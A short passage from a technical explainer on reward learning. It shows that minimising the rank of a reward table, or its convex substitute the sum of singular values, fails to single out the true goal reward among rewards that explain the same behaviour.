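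Low rank is another form of simplicity. We can write the reward as a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The table has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of the same row. The goal reward has rank 1, because its only nonzero row is (1, 1, 1, 1), while the equivalent version has rank 4. Minimising the rank is hard in general, so the usual convex substitute is to minimise the sum of the table's singular values. This sum is smaller for the goal reward (2) than for the equivalent version (2.52). But the average of the two rewards explains the same behaviour and has a sum of 1.91, so this method doesn't recover the true reward either.
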